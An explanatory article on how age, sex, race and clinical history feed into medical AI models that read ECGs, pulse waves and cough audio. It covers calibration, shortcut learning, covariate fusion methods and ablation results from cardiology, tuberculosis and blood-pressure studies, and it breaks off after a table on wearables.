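# Patient Demographics and Clinical History as Inputs to Medical AI: Accuracy, Shortcuts and Fairness

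## What are covariates, signals and shortcuts in medical AI?

Many medical AI models diagnose disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity taken through electrodes on the skin. Suppose such a model receives the ECG of a 72-year-old woman who smokes. The ECG may be its only input, or the model may also take her age, sex and smoking status. If it does, the same ECG can produce a different result for her than for a 30-year-old man. A doctor reading the ECG would usually want this information. Whether a model should have it is less clear, because heart disease is common at 72, and a model that relied on her age and ignored her ECG would still be right fairly often.

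An ECG is a physiological signal, a recording of the body's activity over time. Other examples are the pulse wave that a smartwatch measures with light (PPG), brain waves (EEG) and the sound of a cough. A computer handles each of these as a long list of numbers. *EchoNext* (Elias and Finer, 2026) provides 100,000 ECGs from a New York hospital. Each lasts ten seconds and has 250 samples a second from 12 electrical views of the heart, for a total of 30,000 numbers. A covariate is any fact about the patient that the model receives besides the signal.

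Hospitals already have access to models of this kind. In June 2026, NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared EchoNext, which looks for structural heart disease, such as faulty valves, thickened walls or weak pumping. Doctors normally need an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, to find these problems. The small research model that accompanies the public dataset uses the ECG trace, age, sex and five measurements from the ECG, such as heart rate. It does not use smoking history, so it would treat the 72-year-old exactly like a non-smoker with the same trace, age and sex. NewYork-Presbyterian describes the cleared product as using only data from standard 12-lead ECGs.

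### How a network comes to diagnose

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers train it on recordings with known answers. Elias and Finer took their answers from echocardiograms. For example, an ECG counted as diseased if the matching echocardiogram showed that the heart's main chamber pumped out 45% or less of its blood with each beat. EchoNext is a convolutional network, which scans the recording in short segments, according to Physics World. The network turns each ECG into a probability of disease. A training procedure compares that probability with the known answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats this over the whole collection many times. Researchers then measure the network's accuracy on test data from patients not included in the training.

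The procedure strengthens any pattern that lowers the error, whether the disease causes the pattern or merely tends to occur with it.

Covariates enter the same calculation as the signal, and engineers call the way a model combines the two fusion. CHARGE-AF, a score for the five-year risk of atrial fibrillation (a common irregular heart rhythm), includes many of the usual covariates. According to *Machine Learning and Arrhythmia*, it uses age, race, height, weight, blood pressure, current smoking, blood-pressure medication, diabetes, and any past heart attack or heart failure. The main covariates it leaves out are symptoms. UTICalc, a calculator that estimates whether a feverish small child has a urinary tract infection, uses how high the fever is and, in its later version, how long it has lasted. Signal models can also use medical history. *Deep learning model for identifying significant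 tricuspid regurgitation using standard 12-lead electrocardiogram* describes a network for detecting a leaking heart valve, and its best version also received past diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure.

"Covariate" has broader and narrower meanings. The glossary in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), written for researchers who report prediction models, treats "covariate", "predictor", "feature" and "input" as synonyms. For a model that reads an ECG, it is more useful to limit "covariate" to the inputs other than the ECG signal.

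### Two ways to be accurate

The most common metric for these models is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the fraction of all pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the model gives the sick patient the higher score. If a model scores two patients with a disease at 0.8 and 0.4, and three without it at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six such pairs. The sick patient has the higher score in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is five sixths, or about 0.83. A model that guesses gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

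The AUROC depends only on the order of a model's scores. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then appear safe. Researchers therefore also need to check calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the disease.

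The gap between the two kinds of accuracy can be large in practice. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested the public EchoNext research model on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. The model had a good AUROC of 0.835 for weak pumping, but its average predicted risk was about 40%, while 16% of the patients had the condition. It also overstated this risk on its own New York test data, so the error came from the model rather than the move to Boston. A covariate can improve either kind of accuracy without improving the other.

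### Confounders, proxies and shortcuts

A confounder is a variable linked to both the input and the diagnosis, which makes the two appear more closely related than the disease's effect on the signal can explain. Age is the obvious example in cardiology, because ECGs change as healthy people get older and heart disease also becomes more common. As a result, ECG changes caused only by ageing tend to occur alongside heart disease.

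In the Boston data, structural heart disease was present in 31.7% of patients under 65, 50.9% of those aged 65 to 79, and 69.5% of those aged 80 or more. The published counts imply that a rule using only these three age bands would reach an AUROC of about 0.66. This is a crude demographics-only baseline, a model that researchers build without the signal to see what the signal adds. The real model scored 0.790 across all patients, but 0.773, 0.751 and 0.732 within the three bands. Every band falls below the overall figure, so the model must be better at ranking patients from different bands than patients in the same band. Age, or something correlated with it, presumably supplies part of that advantage. A matched test set removes the advantage because its patients with and without the disease are alike in age or other covariates the researchers choose.

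A proxy is a feature that carries information about another variable. An ECG, for example, is a proxy for the patient's age and sex. In *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025), ten models estimated age from the ECG with an average error of roughly 8 to 11 years, compared with 15 for the baseline, and the best of them identified sex with an AUROC of 0.933. A model can therefore infer age from an ECG even when age is not one of its inputs.

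A shortcut is a rule that predicts well in the training data through an association that fails where the model is used. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) lists the tube among the known shortcuts in chest X-rays. A network that detects tubes will perform well on past patients but miss the untreated patients it was meant to find. The paper also mentions the hospital as a source of shortcuts. Scanners leave a recognisable style on their images, so a network can learn to associate a cancer hospital's style with cancer because more of its patients have the disease.

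### Three roles for one covariate

A covariate such as age can be a real risk factor. In the home ECG recordings used in *Prediction of atrial fibrillation from at-home single-lead ECG signals without arrhythmias*, atrial fibrillation appeared in 2.2% of recordings from people under 65 and 6.5% of recordings from people 65 or over. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) give sex as another example, because it is a risk factor for breast cancer, and note that a model that ignores such risk factors may do worse for patients. But a model that relies too heavily on a real risk factor can do worse for unusual patients, such as a man with breast cancer.

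A covariate can also stand in for something that nobody measured. The first version of UTICalc, from 2018, used whether a child was Black to help estimate the probability of a urinary tract infection. Race does not itself cause these infections, so if it improves the estimate, it must do so by tracking some other difference that the records lack. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, warn that race is a poor substitute for genetic or biological variation because it can bring stereotypes into the model in place of the biology.

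The link may also be an artefact of how the data were assembled. Brown and colleagues deliberately created such a link in a set of chest X-rays from patients with and without fluid around the lungs. The two groups initially differed in average age by only about three years. Discarding some of the older patients without fluid and some of the younger ones with it widened the gap to 11.2 years. The AUROC of their networks rose from 0.882 to 0.901, though nothing about the disease had changed, and fairness across ages got much worse. They also trained networks on a version of the data with the age difference removed. Among networks that carried similar amounts of age information, error rates varied by an average of 47% per decade of patient age after the biased training and by 1.6% after the balanced training.

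Hospitals can do the same thing by accident. The EchoNext dataset includes only patients who had both an ECG and an echocardiogram within a year. Elias and Finer acknowledge that this may bias the selection. If doctors order an echocardiogram for a 30-year-old only when they strongly suspect disease, but order one more readily for an 80-year-old, the 30-year-olds in the data will be far sicker than 30-year-olds in general.

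Age can play all three roles at once. Heart valves stiffen with age, so being 72 is a real risk. Age also stands in for things missing from the woman's record, perhaps how long she has smoked or had high blood pressure. And her hospital's referral habits partly determine how many of the 72-year-olds in its data had the disease. The network receives age as a single number, which does not separate the three. Brown and colleagues therefore treat the effect of such a variable as the sum of a biological effect, which may help, and a shortcut effect, which may harm.

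### Diagnosis and prediction

A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease now, while a prognostic model estimates the probability of a future event. A disease that is already present may have altered the signal, but one that will begin in four years may not have changed it yet. The best remaining guide is then how often the disease occurs in people like this patient. Age should therefore matter more the further ahead a model predicts.

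Sun, Kalmady and colleagues (2023), in *Towards artificial intelligence-based learning health system for population-level mortality prediction using electrocardiograms*, tested this with 1.6 million ECGs from Alberta, Canada, and death as the outcome. Their AUROCs were:

| Inputs | Death within 30 days | Death within 1 year | Death within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.680 | 0.716 | 0.776 |
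| ECG | 0.843 | 0.812 | 0.798 |
| ECG, age and sex | 0.852 | 0.826 | 0.828 |

The row for age and sex probably comes from a different, healthier group of patients. The precision and recall that Sun and colleagues report for it imply that only about 1% of those patients died within 30 days, against 7.6% in the evaluation cohort. The other two rows do look comparable, and together they form an ablation, which tests what an input contributes by removing it. The gain from adding age and sex to the ECG grew with the forecast period, as expected, from 0.009 at 30 days to 0.014 at one year and 0.030 at five years. Few outcomes are as closely tied to age as death, though, so the trend might be weaker for a forecast of one particular disease.

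In *Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms*, Kalmady, Salimi and colleagues (2024) used the same Alberta recordings to diagnose 15 heart and circulation conditions. Adding age and sex improved the results for every condition except blood clots in the lung. The researchers describe the gains as significant but small.

### What a record of race contains

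Race differs from the other covariates because no instrument measures it. It is a social category, and a model receives only an entry from an administrative record. The EchoNext dataset merges race and ethnicity into a single field with six permitted values: Hispanic, white, Black, Asian, other and unknown. Otabor and colleagues collected race entries from admission and emergency department records and, when a patient's entries disagreed, used the most frequent informative one. "Other or unknown" covered 9.7% of their patients and 22.4% of those in New York. The entry may still correlate with health through income, neighbourhood, access to care or the way doctors treat people, and these links can differ between cities. A race-aware model takes the recorded category as an input. The EchoNext research model is race-unaware because race is in the dataset's files but is not one of the model's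 seven inputs.

### Does it help, and whom?

For every covariate, we need to know whether it still helps on new patients at a hospital that had no part in the training, and which patients it helps or harms. A good average result on the original data answers neither question. The EchoNext research model's AUROC fell modestly, from 0.820 on its own test set to 0.790 in Boston, but those two figures cannot show whether using age and sex reduced the drop or contributed to it.

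UTICalc shows why the second question has to be answered separately. In 2022 its developers removed race and added the duration of the fever and any previous urinary infection. Anderson and colleagues compared how the two versions affected the decision to take a urine sample by catheter, an uncomfortable procedure for a small child. The overall rate of catheterisation barely changed. Among Black children, the decision changed from no catheter to catheter for 27 and from catheter to no catheter for 7. Among the other children, it changed for 8 and 35 respectively. The new version came closer to detecting infections equally often in both groups. But the estimated value of the resulting care to patients, on a scale that weighs costs and outcomes, was nearly the same for the two versions, at 0.9504 and 0.9499. Because the developers changed three inputs at once, the comparison cannot isolate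 the effect of race.

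## How can a patient's age or sex help a model read a signal?

Age and sex can improve a diagnosis in two legitimate ways. They affect how likely the disease is before the signal is considered, since many diseases are more common in older people or in one sex. They also affect what the signal means, since the same disease can produce different signals in patients of different ages or sexes. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts these two effects in separate terms.

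The rule is easiest to read in odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A 10% risk, for example, is odds of 10 to 90, or 0.11. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. For a patient with signal s and covariate a:

log-odds of disease given s and a = log( p(s | disease, a) / p(s | no disease, a) ) + log-odds of disease given a

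The last term is the base rate, which depends only on how common the disease is among people with the same covariate. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the signal occurs in those of these people who have the disease and those who don't. A ratio of 1 means the signal is no evidence either way.

### Base rates

Suppose a disease affects 2% of the 45-year-olds who come to a clinic and 10% of the 75-year-olds, and a certain ECG finding is five times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it, at both ages. A 45-year-old starts with odds of 2 to 98, or 0.020. The finding multiplies these odds by five to give 0.102, a probability of about 9%. A 75-year-old starts with odds of 0.111 and ends with odds of 0.556, a probability of about 36%.

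So the same finding should lead to a risk four times as high in the older patient. A model given only the finding would have to give both patients the same estimate. If the clinic saw equal numbers of each age, the best single estimate would be 24%, which is far too high for the younger patient and too low for the older one. Age is such strong evidence in this example that a 75-year-old has a higher risk before the ECG (10%) than a 45-year-old has after a positive one (9%).

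The base rate adds the same amount to the log-odds of every 75-year-old, so it cannot change how a model ranks one 75-year-old against another. Any gain in AUROC from the base rate therefore disappears in a test set matched on age. The gain remains in a clinic that sees both ages, if the 2% and 10% base rates are right for that clinic.

### When the same trace means different things

The example assumed a likelihood ratio of five at both ages. For several of the most important ECG findings, however, cardiologists do not assume that the ratio is the same at both ages.

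A patient's sex can help a model interpret ST elevation on an electrocardiogram. The ST segment is the part of the trace between the large spike of each heartbeat (the QRS complex) and the T wave that follows. A heart attack from a blocked artery often raises this segment, but many healthy people have some elevation too. Healthy women generally have less of it than healthy men (Vitali, Azzolini and colleagues, 2026, *Sex differences in electrocardiographic patterns among patients with acute coronary syndromes*), so a modest elevation is more suspicious in a woman.

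The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, a joint standard from European and American heart societies, sets different limits for this reason. In V2 and V3, two of the six chest leads, it requires an elevation of 2.5 mm (0.25 millivolts) in men under 40, 2 mm in older men and 1.5 mm in women of any age. An elevation of 1.7 mm in both leads would meet the standard in a woman but not in a man. The limit in all other leads is 1 mm for everyone.

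Doctors also use different limits for men and women when they read the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. A long interval signals a risk of dangerous heart rhythms. Doctors correct the interval for heart rate and commonly consider it too long above about 450 milliseconds in men and 460 in women. Among 841 patients with a heart attack or a closely related condition, Vitali and colleagues found medians of 433 milliseconds in men and 444 in women. Programs that interpret ECGs have applied such limits for decades. The University of Glasgow's program, for instance, takes age and sex into account.

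Fixed limits handle sex more easily than age. A man's limit for ST elevation drops by half a millimetre on his 40th birthday, although his heart does not change suddenly that day. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* describes a similar difficulty with troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. It recommends separate troponin limits for women and men. Age matters as much as sex for this test, but no manufacturer has sought approval for age-adjusted limits, partly because most studies of healthy people include too few of the youngest and oldest. A model given age as a number could in principle learn a gradual change instead of a step, but it would also need enough patients at both ends of the age range.

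### The same heart attack in different bodies

The limits for ST elevation reflect healthy people's traces, which determine the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The numerator depends on traces from people having heart attacks, and it is harder to study because no two patients have the same heart attack. Smith, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Female anatomies disguise ECG abnormalities following myocardial infarction*, avoided this problem by using computer models of the heart and torso. They built the models from the MRI scans of 40 people, half of them women, then shifted and rotated each heart to produce 1,720 anatomies. For each anatomy, they simulated a healthy heart and an early and a later stage of a heart attack in each of two places, giving 8,600 ECGs. The cells behaved the same way in male and female hearts, and the early damage always covered 16% of the heart muscle, so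 any difference between the sexes had to come from anatomy.

When a blockage affected the front of the heart, ST elevation in lead V4 averaged 0.332 millivolts in male anatomies and 0.185 in female ones. The diagnostic limit in V4 is 0.1 millivolts for both sexes, so the female average was much closer to the level at which the blockage would be missed. The difference arose mainly because women's hearts sit higher in the chest, which puts the damaged area further from the electrodes relative to the size of the heart. The angle between the electrodes and the damage explained a smaller part of the difference.

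The duration of the QRS complex differed for another reason. Damage slows the electrical wave through the heart and widens the QRS, and cardiologists regard a duration under 100 milliseconds as normal in both sexes. After the simulated heart attack, the QRS exceeded 100 milliseconds in 55% of male anatomies but only 20% of female ones. Heart size accounted for at least 85% of the gap, because the wave crosses a smaller heart sooner. Healthy hearts show the same difference, and when *rECGnition_v1.0* (2024) trained a classifier to tell men from women by their normal ECGs, QRS duration was a dominant feature.

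Sex is a proxy here for the size and position of the heart, which change the trace. A model given only her sex would make the wrong correction for a tall woman with a large heart. Smith and colleagues suggest correcting for height as well as sex, which would need no scan, and they suspect that body mass index matters for ST elevation. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the simulation is based on 40 people and has none of the noise of a real recording. It also leaves out the effect of breast tissue on electrode placement, which the researchers expect would widen the gap.

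Real patients show a difference in the same direction, but its cause is less clear. In *Characterizing acute ischemia via ECG*, Rodríguez-Carbó, Mincholé and Pueyo (2026) analysed recordings from 102 patients taken while doctors blocked a coronary artery with a balloon for a few minutes. They compared the change in each patient's ST segment with its normal variation before the procedure. The typical change peaked at about 47 times that variation in men and 30 times in women. It peaked after about two minutes in patients over 60 and built up more gradually in younger ones. However, once the researchers adjusted for how much heart muscle had lost its blood supply and how severely, neither sex nor age was associated with the ST change. Only 35 patients, 13 of them women, had the scans needed for that adjustment, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

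In hospital data from Vitali and colleagues, the first ECG was normal in 15% of the women and 9% of the men, all of whom turned out to have a heart attack or a related condition. If normal ECGs were equally common in men and women who come in with chest pain but have neither, the likelihood ratio of a normal ECG would be roughly 1.7 times as high for a woman, so a normal result should reassure her doctor less.

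Anatomy may not fully explain the difference. The women were older, with a median age of 76 against 68 for the men, and 29% of them had no significant narrowing of the coronary arteries, compared with 9% of the men. A model could benefit from the difference whatever its cause, but the difference is more likely to hold at another hospital if it comes from anatomy than if it comes from the mix of patients.

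### How a covariate enters the network

Whether a model can learn either effect depends partly on how it fuses age and sex with the signal. Developers first have to turn both into numbers. *Analysis of an adaptive lead weighted ResNet for multiclass classification* (2021) scaled age to a value between 0 and 1. *Enhancing Deep Learning-based 3-lead ECG Classification with Heartbeat Counting* (2022) encoded age and sex as a list of 11 numbers, with one for each of seven age bands, one for each of the two sexes, one for an unknown age and one for an unknown sex. Each number is 1 if it applies to the patient and 0 if it doesn't. This lets the network learn a separate effect for each age band, but a 42-year-old and a 56-year-old get the same age encoding.

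**Concatenation** is the simplest fusion method. The 2021 network reduces the ECG to 512 numbers, called features, and then appends age and sex to the list before the classifier. If the classifier is a single layer, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

log-odds = (weighted sum of the ECG features) + (weight × age) + (weight × sex) + constant

Concatenating age and sex before the last layer has the same form as Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio that ignores these covariates. In the clinic example, the base rate rises by 1.70 on the log-odds scale between ages 45 and 75, so the network could reproduce it with a weight of about 0.057 per year of age. But the network cannot let age or sex change the importance of a particular finding. The weight for sex could make up for women's lower ST elevation only by raising the score of every woman's trace, including those with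 no sign of a heart attack. In practice, the network can partly get around this because the ECG itself contains information about sex. Chen and Seita (2026), in *TIBECG*, recovered sex from a single lead with a median AUROC of 0.79.

Concatenating age or sex earlier in the network can let the model express both the base rate and a likelihood ratio that varies with the patient. *Feature-wise transformations*, an online explainer, shows that appending a covariate to the input of any layer is equivalent to adding a covariate-dependent constant to each of that layer's outputs. In the middle of a network, the next step is usually nonlinear, such as replacing every negative number with zero. For example, a unit could take the ST elevation in V2, subtract 2 mm for a man of 50 or 1.5 mm for a woman, and replace a negative result with zero. For an elevation of 1.7 mm, it gives 0 for the man and 0.2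 for the woman. For a flat trace, it gives 0 for both. The network has then learned a sex-specific limit without raising every woman's score.

**Gated addition** converts the covariates into a list of the same length as the ECG features. It multiplies each number in that list by a gate, a value between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the corresponding feature. When this step comes just before a single output layer, its effect depends on how the network calculates the gate. If the gate uses only the covariates, patients with the same covariates get the same addition whatever their traces, so the addition can express only the base rate. If the gate also uses the ECG, age can count for more on some traces than on others, which allows both effects. Bayes' rule gives no general reason for such a gate to ignore age when the trace is clear, since strong evidence from the signal outweighs the base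 rate even when the base rate is included.

**Feature-wise modulation** both multiplies and adds. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, developed it for answering questions about pictures, where the question determines how the network processes the image. In a medical model the covariates take the place of the question, and researchers have tried this with lung sounds. A small network reads the covariates and calculates a scale and a shift for each feature of the signal:

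new feature = scale × old feature + shift

Feature-wise modulation can express both effects even just before a single output layer, where its shifts add up to a base rate and its scales change how much each finding counts. For example, if one feature measured the ST elevation in V4, scaling it by 1.8 for women and 1 for men would make the two averages from the simulation equal, but it would also magnify the noise in women's traces. Perez and colleagues note that concatenation is the special case in which the scale is always 1.

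Developers can also set up the method so that the covariate has no influence at the start of training. *Rate as a Feature, Not a Nuisance* (2026), which applies the method outside medicine, writes the scale as 1 plus a learned amount and sets both that amount and the shift to zero at first. The covariate affects the network only once training on the data changes those values. The extra layers made that small network about 30% larger.

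**Separate models** for each group are the most flexible option. A model trained only on women learns the base rate for women and how each finding relates to disease in women. But each model has less data to train on. Two sexes and seven age bands make 14 groups, so even the 100,000 ECGs in the EchoNext dataset would leave only about 7,000 per model if the groups were equal in size. Some groups would have very few patients with the disease, and their models could fit chance patterns in those cases instead of real differences. A compromise is to share most of the network between groups and keep some parts specific to each.

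With language models that also accept signals, the developer can put the patient's details as **text in a prompt**, such as "72-year-old woman, smoker", next to the ECG recording. The model converts the words and the ECG into lists of numbers, and its attention layers repeatedly mix the two, calculating how strongly each item should influence the others. This method can express both effects and handle a medical history that does not fit into fixed fields. But the model has no single weight for age that someone could inspect, and rewording the same facts may change its answer.

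A model that can express both effects will not necessarily perform better. *EfficientECG* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a network that received the same ECGs, ages and sexes. In its data, the frequency of ST changes varied with age and sex, while that of normal rhythm hardly did. One version used attention, which calculated weights from age and sex and multiplied the ECG features by them. The other omitted this step. The version with attention scored 0.866 and the other 0.856 on a measure that combines missed findings and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. However, the attention version also had about 565,000 more adjustable parameters, and the scores come from a single test set, so this is weak evidence that the improvement came from letting age and sex change how the network reads the ECG.

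## How much accuracy do demographics, lifestyle and history add?

A network that can use age and sex may still gain little accuracy from them. Researchers measure the gain with an ablation, which ideally compares three models: one that receives only the signal, one that receives only the covariates, and one that receives both. All three need the same patients and the same split into training and test data. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy may come from the patients instead of the inputs.

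Comparing the combined model with the signal-only model shows what the covariates add, and comparing it with the covariates-only model shows what the signal adds. The second comparison matters because recording a signal takes equipment and time, while asking someone's age takes almost no effort. If a study omits the covariates-only model, readers can't rule out that the combined model ignored the signal. They also need the combined model's results to tell whether the two inputs carry the same information.

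The accuracy of two inputs does not simply add up. A formula exists for an idealised case, in which each model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in sick and healthy patients, and the signal and the covariates are unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis. It first converts each AUROC to z, the point on a standard bell curve with that fraction of the area to its left. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a z of 0, and 0.84 gives about 1. Then:

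z(both)² = z(signal)² + z(covariates)²

For example, a signal and a set of covariates that each reach 0.70 would reach 0.77 together if they carried independent information, but would stay at 0.70 if they carried identical information. Most real inputs probably fall between these two cases, since an ECG and a date of birth, for instance, both partly reflect age.

### Tuberculosis from the sound of a cough

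A phone app that recognised likely tuberculosis from a cough could help clinics decide whom to test first. *Solicited Cough Sound Analysis for Tuberculosis Triage Testing* (Huddart, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset for building one. It covers 2,143 adults who came to clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam with a cough that had lasted at least two weeks. They coughed for a smartphone recording, answered a questionnaire and gave sputum for the laboratory tests that determined their diagnosis.

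Kafentzis and Selisios (2026), in *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, used the public half of the data, which contains 9,772 half-second recordings from 1,105 people, 295 of them with tuberculosis. They summarised each recording as 261 numbers that describe its mix of frequencies. They trained two standard models on these numbers, logistic regression and CatBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. A second version of each model also received 16 clinical items: age, sex, height, weight, heart rate, temperature, cough duration, coughing blood, fever, night sweats, weight loss, smoking in the last week, and four answers about earlier tuberculosis.

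The researchers divided the people into ten groups and tested each group with a model trained on the other nine, so no one's coughs appeared in both training and test data. This matters because a model can learn to recognise a person's cough or phone. Kafentzis and Selisios cite an earlier study of the same recordings that reported 98% sensitivity (the share of sick patients a model flags) and 96% specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). That study does not state whether it kept each person's coughs together.

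With this stricter split, both kinds of model reached an AUROC of 0.70 from the cough alone. Adding the clinical items raised it to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.81 for CatBoost. CatBoost's sensitivity rose from 69% to 78% and its specificity from 58% to 67%. If tuberculosis were as common as in the study, then among 1,000 clinic patients with coughs, CatBoost with the clinical items would miss about 59 cases instead of 83 and flag about 242 people without the disease for testing instead of 308.

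The improvement is large, but the study did not test the clinical items alone, so its results don't show how much the cough adds to them. The questionnaire might reach 0.81 by itself, in which case the cough added nothing, or by the formula above it might reach only about 0.76, with the cough supplying the rest. *Predicting Tuberculosis from Real-World Cough Audio Recordings and Metadata* (Kafentzis, Tetsing and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the same 9,772 recordings, also found about 0.70 from the cough and 0.81 with the clinical items added, but did not test the clinical items alone either.

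*Accelerating Cough-Based Algorithms for Pulmonary Tuberculosis Screening* (2025) describes the competition these data come from. The eleven entries that used only coughs scored between 0.689 and 0.743, and the six that used both coughs and clinical items scored between 0.78 and 0.83. The organisers also trained a model on the clinical items alone. It scored 0.817, higher than every cough-only entry and at least one of the entries that used both.

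The best combined entry reached 0.832, and the organisers take its lead over the questionnaire as support for using both. The lead is only 0.015, and the comparison favours the combined side because it sets the best of six entries against a single model that the organisers built as a check. The 95% confidence intervals largely overlap (0.795 to 0.863 for the combined entry and 0.778 to 0.850 for the questionnaire). The questionnaire was slightly ahead, at 0.004 against 0.003, on the competition's own ranking measure, which counts only the part of the curve with at least 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity. If the best cough model and the questionnaire had carried unrelated information, the formula predicts a combined result of about 0.87. The cough probably adds something, but it seems that either the questionnaire already contains much of the same information or the entrants' models failed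 to combine the two well.

The gain also can't be credited entirely to demographics. The inputs included weight loss, fever, night sweats and coughing blood, which are symptoms of tuberculosis that a nurse would ask about anyway. Neither the competition nor the two later studies measured the effect of these symptoms separately from that of age and sex.

### Blood pressure without a cuff

A smartwatch can record the pulse wave continuously, and several research groups have tried to use this signal to estimate blood pressure without an inflatable cuff. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between the estimate and the cuff or arterial reading, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

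Mathew, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods*, trained five network designs on pulse waves from hospital databases. They trained each design once on the pulse wave alone and once with age, sex and body mass index added. They then tested every network in two ways: on new recordings from people who were also in the training data, and on 62 people who were not. The errors for systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, were:

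| Network | People also in training: pulse wave alone | With covariates | New people: pulse wave alone | With covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.39 | 5.35 | 6.62 | 6.70 |
| ResNet18 | 5.57 | 5.38 | 6.60 | 6.45 |
| Inception | 6.01 | 4.75 | 6.39 | 6.34 |
| S4 | 6.83 | 7.10 | 6.82 | 6.97 |
| LeNet | 6.64 | 6.76 | 6.67 | 6.61 |

In Mathew and colleagues' results, the covariates did not improve every model, although the abstract says they consistently did. On new people, the systolic error fell for three networks and rose for two, and it never changed by more than 2.3%. For diastolic pressure, the lower number, only LeNet improved on new people, by 0.02 mmHg.

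The one large gain, 21% for Inception, appeared only when the network had already seen the same people. Age, sex and an exact body mass index often single out one person among the 529 in the training data. A network can therefore learn that a 43-year-old man with an index of 22.7 usually has a systolic pressure of 112, and repeat the number when he comes up again in the test. That knowledge is useless for a stranger. Mathew and colleagues also suspect that the networks overfitted to individuals in this way. (Their total of 1,103 adults is the sum of the training group and the two test groups. Since one test group repeats people from training, the number of different people is probably closer to 591.)

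A much smaller study found the opposite. Kaetheeswaran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Free Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using Multimodal ECG-PPG Fusion*, recorded an ECG and a pulse wave from a Google Pixel Watch on 40 people. Each person had five cuff readings while sitting, standing or after walking. The covariates were age, sex, race, height, weight and a body mass category, and they entered the network by feature-wise modulation. The researchers trained the network on 39 people, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 40. The average errors in mmHg were:

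| Inputs | Systolic | Diastolic |
|---|---|---|
| ECG, pulse wave and covariates | 9.13 | 7.77 |
| ECG and covariates | 9.30 | 7.54 |
| Pulse wave and covariates | 10.90 | 8.25 |
| ECG and pulse wave | 12.99 | 9.96 |
| ECG | 13.57 | 10.63 |
| Pulse wave | 14.55 | 9.37 |
| None (the training group's average) | 15.14 | 9.28 |
| None (120 over 80 for everyone) | 14.33 | 9.26 |

Adding the covariates to both signals cut the error in systolic pressure by 30%. Without them, the signals predicted blood pressure surprisingly poorly. For diastolic pressure, the network with both signals was less accurate than predicting 80 for everyone.

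The comparison doesn't include a network with only the covariates. A network with only the ECG and the covariates did about as well as the full one, so the pulse wave added almost nothing, and the covariates alone might have come close too. Calculating the error on each person's changes in blood pressure, instead of on the raw readings, would isolate what the signals contribute. Blood pressure changed between the five readings, falling after a few minutes of seated rest and rising when people stood up and again after they walked. The covariates stayed the same throughout, so only the signals could follow these changes.

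Kaetheeswaran and colleagues also chose the recording length, eight seconds, by comparing six lengths on the same 40 people. The systolic error ranged from 9.13 to 10.41 mmHg across the six, so 9.13 is probably somewhat optimistic. But the networks with and without covariates differed by almost 4 mmHg, which is too much for the choice of length to explain.

The two blood pressure studies may disagree because they included different people. Mathew and colleagues kept only adults aged 18 to 65 with a normal body mass index and a systolic pressure between 90 and 130. The smartwatch group were aged 19 to 75, with body mass indices from 16.8 to 35.5 and systolic readings from 90 to 182. Blood pressure tends to rise with age and weight, but covariates can only explain differences that are present in the data, and the healthy group had few. Its systolic pressures had a standard deviation of about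 9 mmHg, half that of the smartwatch group. If the readings follow a bell curve, predicting the average for every new person would produce an error of roughly 7 mmHg, compared with 6.34 mmHg for the best network with covariates.

The smartwatch study had only 39 people to learn from, which may also have exaggerated the gain from adding covariates. A network needs many examples to learn what matters in thousands of signal samples, but far fewer to learn that older people have higher blood pressure, so a small dataset favors the covariates.

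### Wearables against age, sex and weight

Two studies of wearables from Google researchers did include all three arms. In *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers*, Esmaeilpour, Heydari and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate blood test results for 819 people from three months of smartwatch data, summarised as averages and variations of steps, sleep, heart rate and similar measures. The demographic inputs were age, gender and body mass index. They tested each fifth of the people with a model trained on the other four fifths, and reported R², the share of the variation between people that a model explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone.

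| Blood test | Demographics alone | Wearable summaries alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol ratio | 0.081 | 0.019 | 0.096 |
| Kidney function | 0.257 | 0.012 | 0.180 |
| Insulin resistance | 0.169 | 0.001 | 0.133 |

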